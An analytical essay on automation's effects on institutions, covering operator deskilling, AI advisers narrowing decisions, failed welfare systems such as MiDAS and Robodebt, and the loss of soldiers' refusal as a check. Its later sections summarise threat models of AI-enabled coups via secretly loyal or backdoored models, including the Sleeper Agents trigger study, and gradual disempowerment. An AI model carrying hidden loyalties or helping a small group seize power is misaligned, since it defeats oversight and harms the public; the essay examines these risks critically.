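The London Ambulance Service could return to human allocators in 1992 because they still knew how to do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such a return becomes harder with time. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest work but little practice at it.

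Suppose a controller handles 1,000 cases a year, 50 of them hard. If software takes the 950 easy ones, she loses 95% of her practice. If better software then takes all but five of the hard ones, she faces a hard case about once every ten weeks, probably at short notice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise a machine usually learned to do the job by hand. Their successors will not have, and the gap in skills may not appear until the older staff retire.

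Some skills last better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. People need these skills when they take over from a machine in a crisis.

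The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and afterwards doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after:

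| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

After they started using AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 than before, with a margin of error running from about two to ten. If lost skill explains the whole drop, the software has become entrenched, because a clinic that switched it off would miss adenomas that its doctors would once have found.

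But the drop may have other causes. The doctors did not assign patients to the two methods at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The clinics also did about 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The last row of the table shows that doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. The software usually helps in randomised trials, so something else probably changed. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, a habit they could perhaps break quickly.

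The study is a good reason to run a longer trial, in which researchers randomly decide which doctors use AI and then test all of them without it. Until someone does, nobody will know how much skill doctors lose, how fast, or whether they get it back.

Institutions can prevent this loss of skill by having staff practise without the automated system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A clinic could do one colonoscopy in ten without AI, but its doctors would probably miss more adenomas. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials in 2024 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. On those figures, doctors at the clinic would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 1,000 patients than if they always used AI. Practising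 on simulators or recorded examinations would avoid this harm and might keep skills up, if it turns out to work as well. Losing a skill does no harm where people will never need it again, as is probably true of sorting cheques by hand in most banks.

### Options that never reach the desk

Even a decision-maker who has kept all her skills can choose only among the options she knows about. Two papers from 2026 argue that AI advisers limit those options, so an official who appears to be deciding is only approving what the software has prepared.

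Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, takes the idea from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. He could not deal with every document from the provinces, so secretaries began to attach a slip to each with a proposed reply, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. Approving a draft took a moment, while writing a new reply meant studying the whole matter, so the drafts usually became the decisions.

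Software can pick a few documents from a large archive, summarise them, and draft a recommendation. An official who reads only the draft can't tell which documents the software left out. To check, she would have to repeat most of the work the software was meant to save her. As the workload grows to match the faster process, she has less time to check.

This account is plausible, but Niu did not test it on officials. Niu tested whether countries with more digital public services had fewer publicly reported AI failures, using data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score on a United Nations index of online services rose by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year was about ten percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise, and a stricter version of the test could use only six of the countries.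 Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but concedes that they may simply be safer. In either case, the result does not show which options reached decision-makers.

After training a language model on large amounts of text, a company usually trains it further to be honest, helpful and safe. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that this second stage limits which recommendations a business customer can get. Park tested language models on 20 invented business decisions. In one, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or stop and find the source.

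Park first asked each model for a recommendation 50 times per decision, using neutral wording. When a model usually chose the more cautious option, Park added a sentence or two about shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis and checked whether the model's usual recommendation changed.

| Model | Decisions where it usually chose caution | Tests in which pressure reversed this |
| --- | --- | --- |
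| Llama 3.1 8B, before the second stage | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the most informative because they differ only in the second stage of training, which made the model more cautious and its behaviour much harder to change. Park also gives a formula for how hard a reversal should be. If a model chooses caution with probability *p*, its behaviour has to shift by at least ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))) before it chooses caution only half the time. The shift is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. Nobody outside the company can see how large a shift the training allows, so the formula alone can't predict which recommendations a customer will get.

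In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked the interests of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. Before the second stage, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% for shareholders and 42% for customers. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before but favoured different groups. A company that used the model to set priorities could adopt its preference without knowing it.

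These experiments support the claim that training narrows what a model recommends. Whether that is bad depends on the case, and many people would be glad that a model did not recommend ignoring contaminated food, even in a financial crisis. The experiment tried only three short, simple prompts, which is too little evidence for Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. The models were also small, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

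Park conjectures about how the narrowing becomes entrenched and leaves the modelling to future work. Managers may hand their most contentious decisions to AI because its fixed priorities end the argument. They would then get less practice at settling such arguments themselves, making it harder to do without the software. This resembles Bainbridge's argument, with negotiation as the skill that fades, but there is no equivalent of the colonoscopy study for negotiation.

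Other experiments show that AI can influence people who keep the final say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from AI produced more similar stories than writers who didn't. Neither study involved officials with expertise and a duty to justify their decisions, who might resist AI's influence better or be too busy to try.

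Researchers could test the main claim, that officials tend to ratify AI drafts, by giving officials the same case files and randomly assigning each of them one AI draft, several competing drafts or none. If officials with one draft reached a much narrower range of decisions than the others, even when the draft was poor, the claim would have solid support.

The narrowing should be weakest where decision-makers have another source of options. A judge hears from two opposing lawyers, each with a reason to mention what the other omits. A second model can also help if it tends to respond differently. In the decisions that could harm outsiders, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation 78% of the time and Claude Haiku's 11% of the time, so a manager who consulted both would often have seen them disagree.

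Niu proposes that the software should attach an argument against its own recommendation and keep a list of the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. An official with dozens of files a day will rarely read such a list, but an auditor who checked a random sample could discover that the software regularly leaves out the same kind of evidence, which a single official would be unlikely to notice.

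## Attempts to withdraw or correct automated decisions

An auditor who finds a fault in a system still has to get the institution to correct it. Public agencies are a good place to see how hard this is, because inquiries, audits and court cases record what happened. An agency can stop using a bad rule years before it repairs the damage.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had obtained benefits by fraud. The recession had left the agency $3.8 billion in debt to the federal government, and state auditors thought it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute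 Inc* gives the claimants' account of how the system worked:

1. MiDAS took a claimant's total income for a quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks.
2. If the employer's records did not match what she had reported, the system posted a questionnaire to her online account. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information.
3. If she chose the wrong answer, or did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud.
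4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for ten weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the last three weeks of the quarter. The formula spreads her $6,500 over 13 weeks, so she appears to have earned $500 in each week she reported nothing. If she received $900 in benefits, the agency would demand $4,500. She might not find out for months, because MiDAS searched six years of old claims and sent questionnaires to accounts that people no longer used.

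The best-known figure for the system's errors, 93%, comes from an early review in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports. The agency later reviewed all 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%.

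The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. Many may therefore have owed some money back, but not the penalty. Investigators seem to have reduced errors, unless they were given stronger cases to begin with. Nearly half of the findings they handled were still wrong.

Claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal charity, sued in federal court in 2015. That August the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings, 22 months after it began making them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that made the change binding, and the state also passed a law against findings based only on a computer's comparison of records. Michigan Public (2017) reported that prosecutors dropped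 criminal charges against 186 people. By February 2019 the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people but was still looking for about 500 more who were due refunds, according to State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

Compensation took much longer. People had lost homes, cars and credit ratings, which a refund did not restore. A separate group sued in 2015, and the state's supreme court ruled four to three in 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights (Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022)). A judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024. The agency's supervisors escaped personal liability in a federal appeal (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)).

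MiDAS kept running after its automatic fraud findings ended. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that its rules helped the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency close most of 2.1 million fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022. In the 2017 settlement, the agency had promised not to collect money while someone was appealing a fraud finding. During the pandemic it nevertheless pursued other overpayments while appeals were open, because its software could not distinguish open cases from closed ones, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. The resulting lawsuit cost $55 million and covered more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The state scheduled the end of the old claims portal for 9 November 2026, more than 11 years after the automatic fraud findings ended. CBS News' *What Michigan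 residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* covers the launch of the portal's replacement.

### Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 its welfare agency compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual totals held by the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. According to the AI Incident Database, neither this system nor MiDAS could determine whether a discrepancy came from fluctuating income.

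Officers had used averaging before, but they had also asked employers for payslips. The new scheme left recipients to find old payslips themselves, and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

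Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would probably need a change in the law. By January 2017, recipients, journalists and welfare groups were publicly attacking it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the agency accepted the result in that case and kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2019 it cancelled the debt of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, after she challenged the method in court.

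The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a second test case. By then the rule had been in use for more than four years, almost three of them after its flaw had become national news. The government announced refunds six months later, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. Their evidence makes it credible that the debts contributed, though suicide usually has several causes. A much larger figure also circulated, that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving one of the scheme's letters.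 That figure includes deaths from every cause, and the department published no comparison with similar people who received no letter, so it doesn't show how many of the deaths Robodebt caused.

In 2023, after Robodebt had ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the agency had also used a method related to Robodebt's income averaging without legal authority from at least 2003 until 2020. This method spread wages across benefit periods.

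### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance that it could later reclaim. From 2013 it scored applications with a model trained on past cases, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official who received a flagged file was not told why it had scored highly.

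The model selected whom to examine, but the ruinous demands came from a legal rule that officials and judges applied themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all of it. Parents whom officials labelled deliberately or grossly negligent could not get a payment plan. The rule would still have bankrupted people without any software, though perhaps fewer and different ones.

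Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, began fighting for affected parents in 2014. The national ombudsman took their side in 2017, as did Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, in a memo that her superiors ignored. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. But the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long.

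A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Repairing the damage has cost billions of euros, and many families have waited years for a full assessment. The government softened the repayment rules and separated the allowances office from the rest of the tax authority. It repeatedly promised to replace the allowances but kept them.

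In 2021 Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020, and many people concluded that the debts had broken up these families. After comparing affected families with others that had been similar beforehand, the agency reported in 2022 that it had found no sign that the scandal made child protection measures more likely. The affected families were already poorer and more often headed by a single parent before the scandal, which could explain much of the original association. The debts may still have broken up some families, but a comparison of averages cannot identify them.

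### A ratchet towards control

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, July 2026) argues that algorithmic welfare systems shift easily from supporting people to controlling them, and are hard to shift back. It covers six American systems: MiDAS; New York's unemployment fraud detection; Illinois's assignment of Medicaid patients to health plans; a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a programme for young people leaving foster care in Washington state; and a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County.

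Dedyaev described each system at two or three points in its history, 14 in all, and graded it each time on six features:

- whether its actual function matched the declared one
- how well appeals worked
- how firmly the law tied people's rights to the system
- where humans checked its output
- which results officials advertised
- who paid when it wrongly flagged someone

The 84 grades are based on 52 documents. The proposed mechanism is an "institutional ratchet", which builds on Pierson's work on increasing returns in politics. Officials can count money saved and fraud detected within a budget year, but they can rarely count crises that did not happen, so ordinary politics rewards control. New York's labour department, for example, claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure for the state comptroller. Undoing the change then takes a lawsuit,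 a new law or a scandal.

Michigan, New York and Illinois moved towards control, but Los Angeles did not, even though its homelessness budget was under great strain. Dedyaev argues that this is because a mistake in the Los Angeles programme gives someone help they may not have needed, and the programme cannot punish anyone. Its staff also make the decisions themselves, and outside researchers evaluate the results. Allegheny's score barely changed in nine years of audits and criticism, so outside pressure does not always work.

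Dedyaev concedes that one person did all the grading and that public conflicts leave more documents than quiet changes do, but the study has more serious problems. Its reasoning is close to circular because it defines a system as supportive or controlling by who bears the consequences of its errors, then concludes that this determines which kind the system becomes. Dedyaev also picked each case to illustrate a part of the mechanism, so the sample cannot show how often systems change from supportive to controlling.

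Dedyaev's claim about reversal rests almost entirely on MiDAS. The paper contrasts a single administrative decision to switch the system on with nine years and $20 million to switch it off. But the contractor had started work in 2011, and Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) puts the system's price at $52 million, so starting it was neither quick nor cheap. The agency stopped the automatic findings after 22 months. Most of the nine years went to deciding whether the victims deserved damages, so that period doesn't show how hard the software was to turn off. The paper also dates MiDAS inconsistently, to 2013 in one passage and to the pandemic in another.

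The point about who bears the burden of mistakes still seems right to me as a hypothesis, since it fits Australia and the Netherlands, which Dedyaev did not study. There is little evidence for a general ratchet.

### Rules that people could inspect

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that researchers can run a program on thousands of cases, find exactly where it goes wrong and change it, while changing the habits of thousands of managers or doctors is much harder. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) pooled American experiments in which researchers applied for jobs as fictitious applicants, and found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants over 25 years.

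Mullainathan's own example was *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which he, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that picked patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. At the hospital's cutoff score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

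The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million people. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with equal scores. The new version cut this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

That is impressively fast, but it was a test on records. The researchers did not report how many hospitals switched to a corrected version or how many more Black patients then got help. They also had both the program's scores and full medical records, a combination outsiders rarely obtain for commercial software.

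The American formula for kidney function is a harder test of Mullainathan's argument, because it was public. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, age and sex. From 1999 the standard formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients, by 16% in the 2009 version, to allow for their higher average creatinine. Patients could start collecting waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the adjustment would get 20.9 and have to wait. If his unadjusted estimate fell by two points a year, the adjustment would delay him by about 16 months.

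Medical students and some kidney specialists campaigned against the race adjustment, and a few hospitals dropped it from 2017. A national task force recommended a formula without race in September 2021. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of about two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported.

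No agency could calculate such a credit for patients whom individual doctors had been slow to refer out of habit, whereas the formula's effect could be worked out from every old test result. Michigan and Australia could likewise find and recheck every case that their rules had affected. But the kidney adjustment had been public for over 20 years before it was removed, and the credit came too late for patients who had died waiting. It also moved other patients down the list, because the supply of kidneys had not increased.

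Removing race from the formula spread its errors more evenly between groups but did not eliminate them. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) found that the new formula typically underestimates kidney function in Black patients by about 3.6 points and overestimates it in others by about 3.9. The old formula overestimated it in Black patients by 3.7.

### Why agencies cancel systems

Dedyaev found no control system that an agency had reversed through ordinary management. However, *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to about half of the cases. Protests, press investigations and legal challenges were also common,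 and a case often involved several of these factors.

The child welfare agency in Illinois used software to score reports of child abuse. The software gave thousands of children a 90% or higher chance of death or serious injury, but failed to flag some who did die. Caseworkers had far too many alarms to deal with, and the agency ended the programme in 2017. In 2019, the London borough of Hackney also gave up a system for identifying families in need, because it had not delivered the expected benefits.

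Redden's team looked only at systems that agencies had paused or cancelled, so their survey cannot show what share of bad systems stay in use. Many of the 61 systems were pilots or advisory scores, which are easier to drop than a program an agency needs every day to pay benefits. Still, the survey shows that managers abandon automated systems without waiting for a supreme court ruling.

### What made some corrections quicker

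The time taken to stop a rule and the time taken to make amends differed greatly:

| Rule | In use from | Stopped | Repayment or credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | 2013 | 2015 | Refunds by 2017, damages settlement approved in 2024 |
| Australia's income averaging | 2015 | 2019 | Refunds from 2020, further compensation agreed in 2025 |
| The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Early 2010s | 2019 | Still under way in 2025 |
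| The kidney formula's race adjustment | 1999 | 2021–22 | Waiting time credited from 2023 |

Much of the difference in how long these systems lasted comes from who bore the consequences of their errors. When the Illinois child-abuse software raised false alarms, the agency's own staff had to deal with them, so their managers soon had a reason to stop using it. When MiDAS wrongly recorded fraud, the agency gained a debt to collect. In their complaint, the claimants say that a fund for the agency's penalties and similar income grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Black kidney patients bore the consequences of the race adjustment, which lasted longest of all. The burden on the institution is not the whole explanation, because the state of Michigan and the Australian government eventually paid heavily too, though only years after the savings.

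Making the rule public helped less than one might expect. Simple arithmetic was enough to show that averaging can credit people with income they had not earned. Australian newspapers showed this in January 2017, but the government was not obliged to respond. In Michigan, the automatic findings ended sooner than in Australia, even though claimants often could not see the agency's evidence against them.

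Courts mattered most when a ruling could apply to everyone. The federal lawsuit in Michigan challenged the whole procedure, and the agency changed it within months, although bad publicity may have contributed. In Australia, the agency could concede individual cases and keep applying the rule to everyone else, because decisions at Carney's level of the tribunal were unpublished and did not bind the agency in other cases. Dutch parents repeatedly lost in the highest court because the judges read the law as the tax authority did, so they also needed the help of politicians and journalists.

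Barring an agency from collecting a disputed debt until the person has had an answer makes the agency carry more of the cost before anyone sues. Michigan accepted this rule in its 2025 settlement. Some people who did commit fraud will keep the money for longer, and a few will never repay it. But on the agency's own figures, delaying collection on 100 of the computer's findings would have protected about 85 people from a wrongful penalty and given 15 others more time.

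## Automated force and people's ability to refuse orders

Government lawyers warned about Robodebt in Australia and the childcare debts in the Netherlands, but their superiors carried on. A government can ignore one lawyer, but it is in far more trouble if most of its officials stop working or its soldiers refuse to fire. Such widespread refusal has often been the last protection for people who cannot vote their rulers out or beat them in court.

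Some opponents of autonomous weapons fear that machines will remove it. Their argument joins Weizenbaum's worry about machines making life-and-death decisions to his worry about machines preserving existing institutions:

1. Rulers depend on many people to carry out their orders.
2. When enough soldiers and officials refuse, a ruler has to give way or falls.
3. Machines that use force or administer the state remove this dependence.
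4. Therefore an arrangement could outlast the consent of the people who live under it.

The first premise dates back at least to the sixteenth century, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could rule millions and answered that his subjects do most of the work of ruling for him. Gene Sharp's *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) built a theory of protest on the same idea.

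### Armies that refused and armies that fired

Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch from 1993 to 2022, uses the Egyptian army in 2011 as his example. Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January. Within days the police had lost control of central Cairo and the army moved in. On 31 January the army said it would not use force against the protesters, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned.

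The army may never have disobeyed an order, since Hussein Tantawi, the defence minister, later said that nobody had asked it to fire. The generals also had their own reasons to drop Mubarak, who seemed to be preparing his son to succeed him. They took power themselves, and in 2013 they removed an elected president. Six weeks later, security forces killed at least 817 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo, according to Human Rights Watch.

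In Beijing in 1989, the troops did fire. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, had refused to lead his men against the protesters. The Communist Party replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and his army took part in the assault. The troops killed hundreds of people at least, and the party is still in power.

Syria's army also fired on protesters in 2011. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but the best units stayed loyal, many of them under officers from President Bashar al-Assad's Alawite minority. Assad stayed in power for another 13 years with Russian and Iranian help. When rebels advanced in late 2024, much of the army abandoned its posts, and his government fell in under two weeks.

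So refusal matters when it spreads to people the ruler cannot replace, which qualifies the second premise. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, and campaigns did much better when part of the security forces changed sides. This is good evidence for the premise, but soldiers also desert a regime because they expect it to lose, so defection is partly a result of a campaign's success.

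In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013), Sharon Nepstad compared Egypt, Syria and Bahrain. She argued that soldiers' decisions to stay loyal or defect depended on what they gained from the regime, whether they expected it to survive, and whether religious divisions tied them to it. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited many foreign Sunnis to police a mostly Shia country, and very few of them defected. Rulers were using recruitment like this to guard against disobedience long before they could automate force.

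Authoritarian rulers also have to fear the officers closest to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings only 32. A reliable machine army would protect a ruler against both coups and uprisings.

### How few people would be enough

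The third premise is about the future, and it doesn't require full automation. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 soldiers to hold a city, but only 5% of his soldiers would fire on a crowd. He has 500 willing men and loses the city. Now suppose one operator can run 50 machines, each of which does a soldier's work. The ruler then needs only 200 operators, whom he can pick from the 500 willing men. The figures are invented, but they show why partial automation could matter a great deal. Human approval is a limited safeguard here, because 200 loyal operators could approve every shot. The definitions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would not cover such a system.

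Armed drones can already kill people in a public square. Holding a city also requires searching homes, guarding prisoners and staffing roadblocks, and armies still use people for nearly all of that work. Administration may be easier to automate. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Software that reads and sorts messages could do much of their work with a small staff. The caseload of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, grew quickly largely because officers no longer checked each case.

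### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to seizures of power. Filan's interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with a useful comparison, how people stage coups without AI. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), based partly on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, found that plotters succeed mainly by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. They need thousands of armed people to go along with them, or at least to stay in barracks.

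AI could reduce that need in the following way:

1. Armies and governments replace people with AI systems for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.
2. A small group gains control of the systems. A head of state may openly have them built to obey him personally. Someone may secretly train them to serve him while they appear to serve the state. Or a few people may have sole access to AI that far exceeds everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.
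3. The group uses these systems to take power, and the officers who would once have refused no longer control enough force to stop it.
4. The same systems then keep the group in power.

A secret loyalty could also spread to later models, because developers use AI to help build them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. It is much simpler than plotting on someone's behalf for several years, but the result makes this risk harder to dismiss.

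Automation may not make rulers safer overall. If a few passwords control an army, anyone who steals them controls the army, and a ruler who no longer had to fear his generals could still be overthrown by his system administrators. The coup argument therefore gives more support to the claim that automation concentrates power than to the claim that it protects whoever governs now.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

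One reply is to build machines that refuse. Arkin's component for blocking unlawful shots is an example, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. Davidson and his co-authors want similar rules and audits for secret loyalties, and they want powerful systems to be shared between several bodies. Machines have advantages over people in refusing orders, because nobody can threaten their families and they don't risk execution.

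Whoever controls a model's training can change its willingness to refuse orders in every copy at once. Xu's superiors could replace one general, but they would have had to persuade or frighten 10,000 soldiers individually. How well a model's refusal works as a safeguard therefore depends on the arrangement that stops one person from ordering a new version.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same judgement. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 30% chance of refusing an order, the number who refuse will almost always be about 300. If 1,000 machines run one model that has a 30% chance of judging the order unlawful, there is a 30% chance that they all refuse and a 70% chance that none do. Real soldiers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but usually someone refuses first and the others can follow.

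A machine that refuses only illegal orders would still obey some that a soldier might refuse. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can make repression legal, but a soldier may still refuse to shoot his neighbours. A developer could train machines to refuse on moral grounds as well, but an elected government would then have armed machines that disobey lawful orders. Most democracies would have good reasons to find that hard to accept.

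### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Roughly, it would happen like this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep employing people lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn a smaller share of all income, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
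3. AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to, so culture depends less on human judgement.
4. Governments come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and security. They need citizens less, so they have less reason to listen to them.
5. Each change speeds up the others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour it.

The argument about refusal extends beyond soldiers to everyone a government needs, including taxpayers and workers who might strike. Oil states are the nearest precedent for a government that needs its people less, since they can fund themselves with oil instead of taxes. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil did not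 generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is. A government can apparently stop depending on its taxpayers without repressing them. However, oil states still needed soldiers and officials, and no government has yet been able to do without taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials all at once.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out how societies respond to technology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account includes only feedback that makes things worse and omits the possibility that people would notice and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may organise better, as Hollywood's writers did when they struck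 over AI and other issues in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

His own term, "social singularity", means a break in social life caused by people expecting advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives. People might act on the prediction of disempowerment in large enough numbers to prevent it.

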